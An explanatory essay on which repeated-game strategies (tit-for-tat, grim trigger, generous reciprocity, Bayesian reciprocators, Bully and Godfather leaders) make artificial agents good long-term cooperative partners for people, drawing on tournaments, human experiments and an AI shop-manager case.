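# Which repeated-game strategies make artificial agents good long-term partners for people

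## What makes an agent a good long-term partner?

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times, and each can react to what the other did before. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have used such games for decades to study how cooperation arises between players whose interests partly conflict. Each player follows a strategy, which is a rule for what to do after every possible history of play. When one player is an artificial agent (a program that chooses its own moves) and the other is a person, the agent's strategy strongly affects whether the two end up cooperating.

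The startup Andon Labs gave Luna, an AI agent built on one of Anthropic's Claude models, $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. Luna hired staff, whose interests only partly overlapped with its own. Both needed the shop to stay open, but a clerk may also want an easy day, which does nothing for profit. One worker came late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. For months it gave warnings and arranged extra training, but none of this affected the worker's contract. Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for its own rules. Luna recommended dismissal, and humans at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

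In a post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs called this "a single event" and conceded that the agent had needed a reminder, so the case is weak evidence about AI managers in general. It does show how a repeated game works. Each shift was a round, and what mattered to the worker on the tenth shift was how little had followed from lateness on the first nine. Luna's strategy was supposed to punish lateness, but in practice it tolerated lateness because Luna had lost the history of earlier shifts and could not react to it.

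### The prisoner's dilemma

The shop example is too complicated to calculate with, so we use the standard model for this kind of conflict, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each cell in the table lists the agent's payoff first and the person's second.

| | Person cooperates | Person defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
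| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the choice that earns a player the most, given what the partner does. Here defection is always the best response, because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. When each player's choice is a best response to the other's, the pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, and neither player can gain by changing alone. The only Nash equilibrium of a single round is for both to defect, which earns them 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both cooperated.

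That payoff of 1 is also each player's maximin value, the highest average payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the partner does. A player who always defects never averages less than 1, while one who cooperates risks 0. The maximin value is the minimum for any bargain, because nobody has a reason to accept less than they could guarantee themselves without the partner's cooperation.

### When repetition makes cooperation pay

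Now suppose that after each round there is a probability δ, called the continuation probability, of another round. The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds if δ is 1/2 and ten if δ is 0.9. Neither player knows which round is the last. This matters because if they knew, both would defect in that round, since no round follows it. Neither would then have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

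The harshest way to defend cooperation is a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for good. If both players use it, each expects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects in the first round gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is the better choice if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

and multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. In words, the defector gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in each round that follows, so the threat deters as long as the players can expect at least one more round.

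Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, punishes more gently than grim trigger and so needs a longer future to sustain cooperation. Because its next move depends only on the partner's last one, only three plans need checking against it: always cooperating, always defecting, and alternating, starting with defection. Constant defection earns the same as it does against grim trigger, so it stops beating cooperation at the same δ of 1/2. Alternating earns 5, then 0, then 5 again, for a total of 5/(1 − δ²). This is no more than the 3/(1 − δ) from constant cooperation only if 5 ≤ 3(1 + δ), that is, if δ ≥ 2/3. When δ is at least 1/2 but below 2/3, grim trigger can therefore sustain cooperation but tit-for-tat cannot.

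These thresholds depend on the payoffs. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) use a dilemma in which the lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, and the same calculation then puts both thresholds at 1/3. They also warn that often only a thin line separates total cooperation from total defection. In the matrix used here, for example, grim trigger deters defection at a δ of 0.51 but not at 0.49.

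Gentleness has a second drawback. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that grim trigger is a subgame-perfect equilibrium and mutual tit-for-tat is not. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the players would still want to follow their strategies after any history, including one that contains a defection. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other is supposed to retaliate, which starts an endless alternation of 5s and 0s worth 5/(1 − δ²) to the retaliator. Forgiving the defection restores cooperation, worth 3/(1 − δ). By the calculation above with the roles changed, the injured player does better to forgive whenever δ is greater than 2/3, and so has a reason not to carry out the threat that sustains cooperation. Grim trigger avoids this problem because defection is a best response to a partner who will defect forever, but a single slip then ends cooperation for good.

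All of this assumes that players care only about their own points, but real people are often kinder. In the trust game, one player can give money to another. The money triples on the way, and the recipient can return some of it or keep it all. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that human players generally give in both roles, although the standard analysis predicts that nobody gives anything. A designer can therefore use the thresholds to work out when cooperation can survive between two purely self-interested players, but not to predict what a given person will do.

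### Too many equilibria

Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Defection by both players in every round is still an equilibrium, whatever δ is. Roughly, a family of results called the folk theorem shows that if the future matters enough, the players can sustain any pair of average payoffs that the game allows and that gives each of them more than the maximin value.

Some of these arrangements are lopsided. In one, the agent defects in every odd round and cooperates in every even one, the person always cooperates, and any departure sets off permanent defection. The agent averages 4 per round and the person 1.5. The person has good reason to resent the plan but can't gain by leaving it, because they would get only 1 per round from then on. With the 5-3-1-0 payoffs, the plan is an equilibrium once δ reaches about 0.85.

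So the players also need to choose the same equilibrium, and a mismatch can leave both much worse off. Suppose the agent follows the lopsided plan while the person plays ordinary grim trigger and expects 3 each. In the first round the agent defects, as its plan requires, and the person responds by defecting from then on. In the second round the agent cooperates, meets defection, and switches to permanent defection too. From the third round on both earn 1. Each player followed a strategy from a workable equilibrium, but the two strategies came from different equilibria. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe this risk for AI systems whose designers each choose an equilibrium slightly better for their own side. They add that standard learning algorithms, without further intervention, tend to converge on mutual defection.

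One way to narrow the choice is to look for a fair bargain. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of the two players' gains, where a gain is a player's payoff minus its maximin value. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this product is (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 for mutual cooperation and (4 − 1) × (1.5 − 1) = 1.5 for the lopsided plan. The egalitarian solution is the outcome that maximizes the smaller of the two gains. Mutual cooperation is also better by this criterion, because its smaller gain is 2 and the lopsided plan's is 0.5.

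The two solutions diverge when the players' stakes differ. Suppose an agent and a person can do a job in two ways and can switch between them from round to round. One way gains the agent 8 points and the person nothing, and the other gains the person 2 points and the agent nothing. The Nash solution splits the rounds evenly, for average gains of 4 for the agent and 1 for the person. The egalitarian solution uses the agent's favourite in only one round in five, for average gains of 1.6 each. Which is fairer depends on whether the points mean the same thing to both. The Nash solution does not depend on the units used for either player, so it would still split the rounds evenly if the agent's points were counted in tens. The egalitarian solution needs a common scale, and it is far from obvious what scale could compare a shop's profit with a clerk's effort.

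### Cooperation in other games

Bargaining solutions help define cooperation in games that, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, have no move labelled "cooperate". Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, compared 25 algorithms for repeated games, ran experiments with people, and counted a round as mutual cooperation when the players reached the Nash bargaining solution. Reaching it sometimes means taking turns, as in their Block Game, where two players divide nine blocks and cooperate by alternating who takes the most valuable set.

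In Chicken, another classic game, two drivers race towards each other. Each does best by holding course while the other swerves, but if neither swerves, both get the worst outcome. A single round has two equilibria in which one driver gives way. That driver gets only the maximin value, so all the gain above it goes to whoever seems more stubborn. A fair outcome is for both to swerve or, with some payoffs, to take turns giving way.

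In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, and hunting it together is an equilibrium even in a single round, so they don't need threats to sustain cooperation. But a hunter who suspects that the other will go after a hare does better to do the same, so two well-meaning players can end up with hares if they aren't sure of each other.

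An agent that plays one of these games well may be a poor partner in another. Toughness helps a player keep its share in Chicken but scares off a nervous partner in the Stag Hunt. Crandall and colleagues therefore tested algorithms on 144 two-player, two-move games, and several rules that succeed in prisoner's dilemmas did not succeed consistently across the whole set.

### Standards for judging a strategy

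The obvious standard is the agent's own total payoff over the whole game. Crandall and colleagues treat this as the final measure of success, and mutual cooperation as something that helps achieve it. The two usually go together. In one of their experiments with people, the correlation between a player's payoff and the share of cooperative rounds was 0.909.

A strategy can also rank high on average payoff but low on its worst result against any partner. Bully insists on the outcome best for itself that its partner would still accept, much like the lopsided plan above. In the same comparison of 25 programs, as games lengthened from 100 to 1,000 to 50,000 rounds, Bully rose from third to second to first on average payoff but fell from seventh to thirteenth to twentieth on its worst result. Average payoff depends on which programs are in the tournament. Bully did well because enough of the others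 gave in, and a person might not.

Even where bullying works, the agent's score doesn't show the effect on the person. Moving from mutual cooperation to the lopsided plan raises the agent's average from 3 to 4, halves the person's from 3 to 1.5, and lowers the joint total from 6 to 5.5. A designer who looked only at the agent's average would see an improvement, so the person's payoff has to be a separate standard. Luna's only target was profit, and an arrangement outside the agent's control protected the clerks. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs employs them itself, on guaranteed pay.

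Speed matters because people play relatively few rounds. The first human experiment in *Cooperating with machines* ran for a little over 50 rounds per game, whereas many learning algorithms need thousands before they cooperate, if they ever do. In a 50-round prisoner's dilemma, two players who defect for 40 rounds and then cooperate average 1.4 points each per round, compared with 2.84 if they start cooperating after four rounds.

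A good long-term partner needs stability, meaning that cooperation lasts once it has begun and recovers from mistakes. It also needs range, which Crandall and colleagues divide into generality, which is success across many kinds of game, and flexibility, which is success with partners the agent knows nothing about beforehand. People are the hardest test of flexibility because they may be generous, suspicious or still learning the rules.

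The last standard is resistance to exploitation. A strategy is exploitable if the partner can gain by insisting on an unfair share. This standard conflicts with several of the others. An agent that cooperates at once and forgives everything is fast and stable, but it gives the partner a reason to defect, as Luna's tolerance did. Grim trigger gives no such reason, but it would have ended the relationship at the first late shift. An agent that learns the best response to whatever its partner does can be just as easy to exploit. If the partner holds out for the 4 and offers 1.5, the agent will learn to accept, because 1.5 is more than 1.

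## How well does simple reciprocity work with people?

An agent can guard against exploitation by cooperating with a partner who cooperates and defecting against one who defects. Rules like this need no model of the partner and almost no memory, and are simple enough to explain in a sentence.

### Four reciprocal rules

The four best-known rules all cooperate in the first round. After that, they differ in how they respond to the previous one.

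| Previous round | Tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Agent cooperated, partner defected | Defect | Cooperate with probability 1/3 | Defect | Defect |
| Agent defected, partner cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Both defected | Defect | Cooperate with probability 1/3 | Defect | Cooperate |

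Grim trigger also depends on more rounds than the table shows, because a defection in any earlier round makes it defect permanently. The 1/3 in generous tit-for-tat holds for the 5-3-1-0 payoffs used here, and a derivation follows.

Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 and switches if it earned 0 or 1. It therefore keeps defecting against a partner who keeps cooperating, and it cooperates again after both defect. With these payoffs, a partner who always defects can exploit it, earning 5 and 1 in turn. This averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, but because the 5 comes first, constant defection is slightly better at any δ below 1.

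### Axelrod's tournaments and their successors

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same 5-3-1-0 payoffs. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the highest average payoff won. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament with 63 strategies, which tit-for-tat also won.

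Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner in a match, because it defects only in reply to a defection. It had the highest average score because it earned close to 3 points per round with so many different programs. Axelrod attributed this to five properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, it isn't designed to beat its partner, and it is simple.

The code for the first tournament is lost, but the programs from the second survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got them running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, so Axelrod's result was likely but not certain. An entry by Otto Borufsen won another 31%. It plays much like tit-for-tat but has ways to end mutual retaliation, and it checks every 25 rounds whether its partner seems random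 or hostile.

The field also suited tit-for-tat. Its programs cooperated 75% of the time, and Knight and colleagues point out that many entrants knew tit-for-tat had won the first tournament and designed their programs to get along with it. When Knight and colleagues added the strategies in the open-source Axelrod-Python library, for a total of 272, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top 16. Most of the leaders were programs that machine learning had tuned for this game. They cooperated with one another and took advantage of weaker programs. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper and colleagues, 2017) reports an earlier library tournament, run 50,000 times with 176 strategies, in which tit-for-tat had no wins.

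Tit-for-tat is not a bad rule. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, drew fields of random size from 195 strategies, and tit-for-tat typically finished about a third of the way down the ranking when there was no noise. In a later version of this work, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) analysed 45,600 tournaments and found no strategy that did well in all conditions. They kept Axelrod's advice to be nice and to reciprocate, with more generosity where mistakes happen. But the winners were often a little envious and quite clever, which contradicted two of his other recommendations. They also added advice to cooperate about as often as the rest of the field does.

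It is doubtful how far any of this applies to people. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed Axelrod's first tournament and concluded that tit-for-tat's success depended on the design of the tournament, the criterion for winning and the payoffs. For example, in a 2004 tournament, a team from Southampton University took the top three places by entering 60 programs that could recognise one another and sacrifice points for a chosen member. Nobody designs the mix of people an agent deals with, so the advice to match the field's level of cooperation is useful only to someone who knows how people play.

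### One mistaken move

Tournaments without noise also don't reveal tit-for-tat's main weakness, the endless retaliation described earlier. If an agent and a person both play tit-for-tat and the agent defects by mistake in round 3, the two will take turns retaliating from round 4 on.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect (mistake) | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
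| Person | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Payoffs | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |

In round 4 the person copies the mistaken defection while the agent copies the person's cooperation, and in round 5 they swap moves. Both now average 2.5 points per round instead of 3.

A second mistake can end the feud or make it worse. In each round of the feud, one player is due to cooperate and the other to defect. If the player due to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the player due to cooperate defects by accident, both keep defecting until the next mistake. When mistakes are rare and equally likely for both players, the pair eventually spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual defection. The average payoff is 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves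 by tossing coins. Rarer mistakes slow the decline to this average but don't prevent it.

Win-stay lose-shift recovers well from the same slip. The agent earned 5 by defecting, so it defects again, while the person earned 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the slip.

### How much should an agent forgive?

Generous tit-for-tat ends feuds by cooperating with probability *q* after its partner defects. A higher *q* ends feuds sooner, but if *q* is too high, the partner can usually defect without retaliation. The aim is to find the highest *q* at which the partner still doesn't gain by defecting.

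Take a long game, so that next round's points count the same as this round's. A partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round the agent retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, and then the partner gets 0 instead of 3. The expected loss is 3(1 − *q*). Defecting once doesn't pay if

3(1 − *q*) ≥ 2, or *q* ≤ 1/3.

If a partner defects in every round, the agent cooperates with probability *q*, so the partner averages 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*. This is at most 3 when *q* ≤ 1/2. The limit for a single defection is stricter, so the most forgiving safe value of *q* is 1/3.

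In a shorter game the agent has to forgive less, because the game is more likely to end before it can punish a defection. With continuation probability δ, the condition becomes 3δ(1 − *q*) ≥ 2, which gives *q* ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ). The limit on *q* is about 0.26 when δ is 0.9. It falls to zero when δ is 2/3, the point at which plain tit-for-tat only just deters defection. The limit also depends on the payoffs. If a player gives up 1 point to cooperate and the partner receives 3, a defector gains only 1 point and risks losing 3, so in a long game the agent can forgive two defections out of three.

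When *q* is 1/3, the injured player in the example retaliates with probability 2/3, and each further retaliation follows with the same probability. On average, a slip leads to two retaliations before cooperation returns. The feud has about a 13% chance of lasting five rounds or more, so this much generosity shortens feuds but does not prevent them.

The tournaments also suggest that forgiveness does little harm when nobody makes mistakes and is much more useful when somebody does. When Knight and colleagues made 1% of moves in Axelrod's second tournament go wrong at random, the overall cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's entry, which has ways of escaping retaliation, came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. In a different test without noise, they added the strategies from a 2012 tournament to Axelrod's field. Generous tit-for-tat with a *q* of 0.33 came third with 2.819 points per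 round, and tit-for-tat came fourth with 2.812.

### How people play one another

People who play the repeated prisoner's dilemma for money respond to the length of the game and the payoffs. *Predicting Human Cooperation* (Nay and Vorobeychik, 2016) combined data from 30 versions of the game, six of them from a 2011 experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette. In those six versions, a lone defector got 50 points, a lone cooperator got 12, and two defectors got 25 each. The versions differed in the reward for mutual cooperation and the probability of another round.

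| Reward for mutual cooperation | Cooperation at δ = 1/2 | Cooperation at δ = 3/4 | Grim trigger can sustain cooperation from δ = | Grim trigger is the safer bet from δ = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 18% | 59% | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 48 | 35% | 76% | 0.08 | 0.39 |

The fourth column applies the grim trigger calculation from the previous section, which predicts behaviour poorly. With a reward of 40 and a δ of 1/2, cooperation is an equilibrium, but people cooperated only 18% of the time.

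The last column accounts for the risk that the partner won't cooperate. Suppose a player thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect in every round. In the 5-3-1-0 game, against a grim-trigger partner, grim trigger earns 3/(1 − δ) and constant defection earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ), as in the previous section. Against a constant defector, grim trigger earns 0 in the first round and δ/(1 − δ) from the later rounds, while constant defection earns 1/(1 − δ). When each strategy's two totals are added, grim trigger does at least as well as constant defection if δ is at least 0.6, whereas 0.5 was enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. Economists call a strategy that passes this test risk-dominant.

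The risk threshold fits the data better. Both versions in which cooperation was an equilibrium but not the safer bet had cooperation rates of 20% or less. The three in which it was the safer bet had rates of 35%, 59% and 76%. As the 35% shows, passing the threshold doesn't guarantee high cooperation. An agent can't change the payoffs, but it can reduce the risk of cooperating by making its rule obvious early.

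Averages like these don't reveal which rules people follow, so researchers list candidate strategies and work out what each would have done in every situation a participant faced. They assume that people sometimes depart from their strategy by mistake. Suppose someone plays cooperate, cooperate, defect, cooperate, and the partner's first three moves were cooperate, defect, cooperate. Tit-for-tat predicts all four of the person's moves, grim trigger three of them and constant defection only one. If people make mistakes 10% of the time, the probability of seeing these four moves is 0.66 under tit-for-tat, 0.07 under grim trigger and 0.0009 under constant defection. A computer then searches for the mix of strategies in the population and the error rate that make the whole set of choices most probable.

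It is hard to infer people's strategies from their moves when neither player ever defects, because tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation all predict the same moves. The estimates also depend on which strategies researchers consider. For one treatment of the 2011 experiment, Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber estimated that 55% of people played tit-for-tat. Yves Breitmoser, who allowed for strategies that randomize, estimated that 90% played a single rule called semi-grim, which usually cooperates if both players cooperated in the previous round, usually defects if both defected, and randomizes between the two if only one defected.

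In *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette asked people for their strategies more directly, by having participants design strategies that then played in their place. Designing a strategy barely changed how people behaved. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger were common choices, and win-stay lose-shift was not. Such experiments usually find that most people play something close to tit-for-tat, grim trigger or constant defection. A reciprocating agent is therefore likely to meet many human partners who use a rule much like its own, but also a good number who defect from the start.

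### People become more lenient when mistakes are possible

Most of these experiments had no noise, but Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) added it in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a study with 384 participants and a δ of 7/8. In the main versions, the computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. Players knew this and learned when their own move had been reversed, but they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. A player who cooperated lost some points, and the partner gained between 1.5 and 4 times as many.

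In games with noise where cooperation was an equilibrium, people cooperated in 49% to 61% of rounds. They were also slow to retaliate. In the round after a partner's first defection, they still cooperated 63% to 77% of the time, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without noise. Forgiveness differed less. After cooperation had broken down, players who had started out cooperating returned to it in 18% to 33% of rounds with noise and 6% to 28% without.

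The estimated strategies fit this pattern. Few people played tit-for-tat. The most common cooperative strategies were tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, a variant of it that punishes twice, and variants of grim trigger that wait for a second or third defection. Lenient strategies earned the most in these games. Win-stay lose-shift was again rare, even in the game whose payoffs Fudenberg and colleagues had chosen to make it an equilibrium. They had suspected that cooperating right after mutual defection would seem odd to most people. An atlas of replications lists one repeat of the study, and FORRT's entry there for *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* records it as successful.

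Lenient strategies can be exploited. A partner who defects in every other round against tit-for-two-tats is never punished. In the 5-3-1-0 game, that partner alternates between earning 5 and 3, for an average of 4, the same as in the lopsided plan of the previous section. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this because the partner can't know which defection will go unpunished. People may be able to use a more predictable form of leniency because few of their partners deliberately test its limits. In every version of the experiment, a substantial minority did defect constantly, but even a lenient strategy soon stops cooperating with such a partner.

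### People against a programmed reciprocator

When people play one another, it is hard to tell a failure to understand the game from a reasonable fear of the partner. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed that fear by having participants play 24 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a program they knew used grim trigger. Participants had to pass a quiz on that rule before they started, and in every round the screen showed what the program was about to do.

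Players earned 75 points each for mutual cooperation and 30 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 120 and a lone cooperator 15. With these payoffs, the threshold is δ = 1/2, as in the 5-3-1-0 game. The best plan is to cooperate in every round if δ is above the threshold and defect in every round if it is below, regardless of anything else about the partner. The researchers ran the experiment with 100 students and 149 online workers, using values of δ from 0.1 to 0.7, and then with 101 other students, using values up to 0.85.

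Only 2% of the first students, 1% of the online workers and 3% of the second students made the best choice every time, but people did respond to δ. Among the first students, cooperation in the opening round rose from about 10% at a δ of 0.1 to 76% at 0.7. Duffy and colleagues calculate from earlier data that cooperation among inexperienced people playing one another would rise only from about 46% to 56% over the same range. Knowing the partner's rule evidently made people pay more attention to the future. But cooperation rose gradually, whereas theory predicts a jump, and more than half opened with cooperation at a δ of 0.4, where defection is best.

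Two mistakes stand out. First, many players defected and later tried cooperating again. This always loses points against grim trigger, because the program never cooperates again in that game, yet 52% of the first students, 54% of the online workers and about 60% of the second students did it at least once. Second, some players cooperated for a while and then defected, hoping the game was about to end. The chance of another round never changes, so there is no good time to do this. In one 15-round game, a student cooperated for five rounds and then defected for the other ten. The student earned 765 points but would have earned 1,125 by cooperating throughout.

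Practice helped only a little. Between the first and second halves of the session, the share of best choices rose from 64% to 66% among the first group of students and from 59% to 62% among the online workers. Attempts to cooperate after defecting became rarer, but guessing when the game would end became more common, rising from 10% to 14% of games among the students. Of these students, 16% earned less than they would have by always cooperating or always defecting, as did 29% of the online workers.

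People in this study didn't need to discover the rule, but they had trouble turning it into a consistent plan. Some evidence suggests that people can also recognise such rules for themselves. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, participants who studied records of past games correctly identified several kinds of strategy, including ones that punish. When a record fitted more than one strategy, they tended to infer a punishing one. However, studying a record at leisure is easier than working out a partner's rule during play.

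Earlier experiments left people less certain about their partner. As Duffy and colleagues recount, Roth and Murnighan in 1978 told participants that their partner was a program but not that it played tit-for-tat. In 1993, Andreoni and Miller told people how likely they were to meet a tit-for-tat program instead of a person, in games of fixed length. People cooperated more when that likelihood was higher. But reciprocity doesn't guarantee cooperation. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people who played OpenAI's GPT-5.2 without being able to chat cooperated only 49% of the time, although the model's play most resembled tit-for-tat.

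The most useful result for a designer is probably the first mistake, trying to cooperate again after defecting. It is a mistake only because grim trigger ignores the attempt, whereas tit-for-tat would return to cooperation one round later. People defect on impulse or misjudge when a game will end, and then want to make up. An agent that never accepts this lowers both sides' payoffs. Duffy and colleagues chose grim trigger because it makes errors easy to identify, so their results are a poor guide to how much people would cooperate with a more forgiving program.

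### Do these rules work only in one kind of game?

All four rules assume that each player has two moves and that one of them is called "cooperate". Many situations aren't like that. Suppose two drivers meet every day at a bridge that is wide enough for one car. If both drive on, they crash. If both wait, they waste time. The fair solution is to take turns. If waiting counts as cooperation, two tit-for-tat drivers will both wait on the first day, then copy each other and keep waiting every day after that. If one of them drove on by mistake while the other waited, they would start taking turns. The same alternation does so much harm in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it would help them.

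Writing a separate rule for the bridge wouldn't be enough, because even two people who deal with each other regularly rarely face the same payoffs twice. A favour might take an hour and save the other person a day one week, then take a day and save an hour the next. Copying the partner's last move makes no sense if the partner was choosing between different things.

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, offer a version of reciprocity that doesn't depend on the names of the moves. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, reciprocates what it takes to be the partner's motives. With two players, it chooses the action that maximizes

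own payoff + *B* × partner's payoff,

where *B* is the agent's estimate of the probability that the partner chooses by this same formula. If *B* is close to 1, the agent gives the partner's payoff the same weight as its own. If *B* is close to 0, it looks only after itself.

Suppose one player can give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. The agent gives when −1 + 3*B* is positive, which means when *B* is above 1/3. It starts with a *B* of 1/2, so it gives to strangers. The remaining probability is spread over the other types the partner might be. In the simplest case these are a selfish player, who counts only its own payoff, and an altruist, who always counts both payoffs equally.

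After each action, the agent updates its estimate with Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each type by the chance that a player of that type would have acted that way. The table shows these updates for the giving game, assuming that 2.5% of actions are the opposite of what the player intended.

| What the agent has seen | Partner is another reciprocator | Partner is an altruist | Partner is selfish |
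|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Partner refuses to give | 5% | 2% | 93% |
| Partner gives | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| Agent refused first, then partner refuses | 66% | 1% | 33% |
| Partner gives twice, then refuses | 66% | 33% | 1% |

If a stranger refuses to give, *B* falls to 5% and the agent stops giving. If the partner has already given twice, the same refusal hardly matters, because it is much more likely to be an accident than selfishness. The agent's forgiveness therefore depends on the partner's record, whereas generous tit-for-tat forgives every defection with the same probability.

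A partner's refusal to cooperate isn't evidence of bad motives if the agent refused first, since a reciprocator would have refused too. To recognize this, the agent has to estimate what the partner believes about it, which could lead to an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid the chain by assuming that both players know which events they have both seen. The agent can then work out the partner's beliefs from that shared record.

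The agent was tested in computer simulations of evolution, in which types that earn more spread through the population. In one set, every interaction was a newly generated giving problem with its own costs, benefits and number of options. Reciprocators became the most common type when each pair met at least three times. With nine meetings per pair, they outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than about 30% of actions went wrong. In another set, reciprocators played the ordinary prisoner's dilemma against fixed rules, including tit-for-tat, its generous version, win-stay lose-shift and an extortion strategy, which tries to earn more than its partner. Reciprocators were the most common type at nearly all settings. Cooperation among the fixed rules broke down when more than 10% of moves went wrong, while the reciprocators tolerated two to three times as many errors.

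This answers only part of the objection, because the new problems were all about whether to give something and to whom. Success there doesn't show that the agent would learn to take turns at a bridge. The agent also has to know what each outcome is worth to its partner, on the same scale as its own payoff, and the egalitarian solution discussed earlier had the same difficulty.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also didn't test the agent with people. In the simulations, the agent's list of possible player types included every type it would meet, but a person may not fit any of them. For example, someone who plays tit-for-tat out of self-interest doesn't choose by the agent's formula, but would look much like a player who does as long as both sides cooperate. The selfish players in the simulated giving problems were easy to spot because they never gave up a point now to earn more later. A selfish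 person who plans ahead could give for as long as that keeps the agent generous, and stop when the relationship is about to end.

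## What happens when an agent leads, and when it only follows?

A reciprocator mostly responds to what its partner has just done. An agent can also pick the outcome it wants and give its partner a reason to go along with it. Littman and Stone (2001) call such an agent a leader in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*. Their follower estimates how its partner plays and learns the best response, as if its own moves did not affect its partner's.

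Their example is an auction of radio licences in which the law forbids bidders to negotiate. Suppose two companies bid every day on two licences, each worth $4 to either company. If they bid on different licences, both win at the opening price of $1 and gain $3. A company that bids on both licences while the other bids on one gains $3.50 on average and leaves the other with $0.50. If both bid on both, each gains $1 on average. These payoffs make the auction a prisoner's dilemma. The companies can't propose a deal, but if one bids on the other's licence, the other can make a threat by bidding on the first company's licence the next day.

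### Bully and Godfather

Bully, the simpler of Littman and Stone's two leaders, works out the partner's best response to each move it could make, then repeats the move that earns it the most given that response. In their version of Chicken, two drivers who both swerve get 3 each, and two who both hold course get 1 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. Bully always holds course because the partner's best response is to swerve, which gives Bully 3.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner's best response to either move is to defect, so Bully defects in every round because it would get 0 by cooperating and gets 1 by defecting.

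To do better there, a leader has to make its next move depend on the partner's last one. Godfather picks a pair of moves that gives both players more than their maximin values, and starts by playing its own half. If the partner plays the other half, Godfather continues. If not, Godfather holds the partner to its maximin value in the next round. In the prisoner's dilemma this is tit-for-tat, but the strategy also works in games with no "cooperate" move. A leader can combine Bully's aim with Godfather's threat, as in the lopsided plan that gives the agent 4 and the person 1.5.

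Littman and Stone paired these leaders with Q-learners, a kind of follower explained below, for 30,000 rounds. The table gives each strategy's average payoff over the last 5,000 rounds with a Q-learner that remembered its own previous move. In their Stag Hunt, two stag hunters get 3 each and two hare hunters get 1 each. If one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 2.

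| Game | Another Q-learner | Bully | Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.95 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.66 | 2.85 | 2.81 |
| Chicken | 2.87 | 3.37 | 2.95 |

Bully is an excellent partner in the Stag Hunt, where the best outcome for Bully is also the best one for the learner. In Chicken, it gets 3.37 and the learner gets about 1.5. Only Godfather brings about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and only if the learner has a memory. With a Q-learner that had no memory, Godfather averaged 1.38, because such a learner can't connect a punishment with the defection that caused it.

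### An account of the partner's gains

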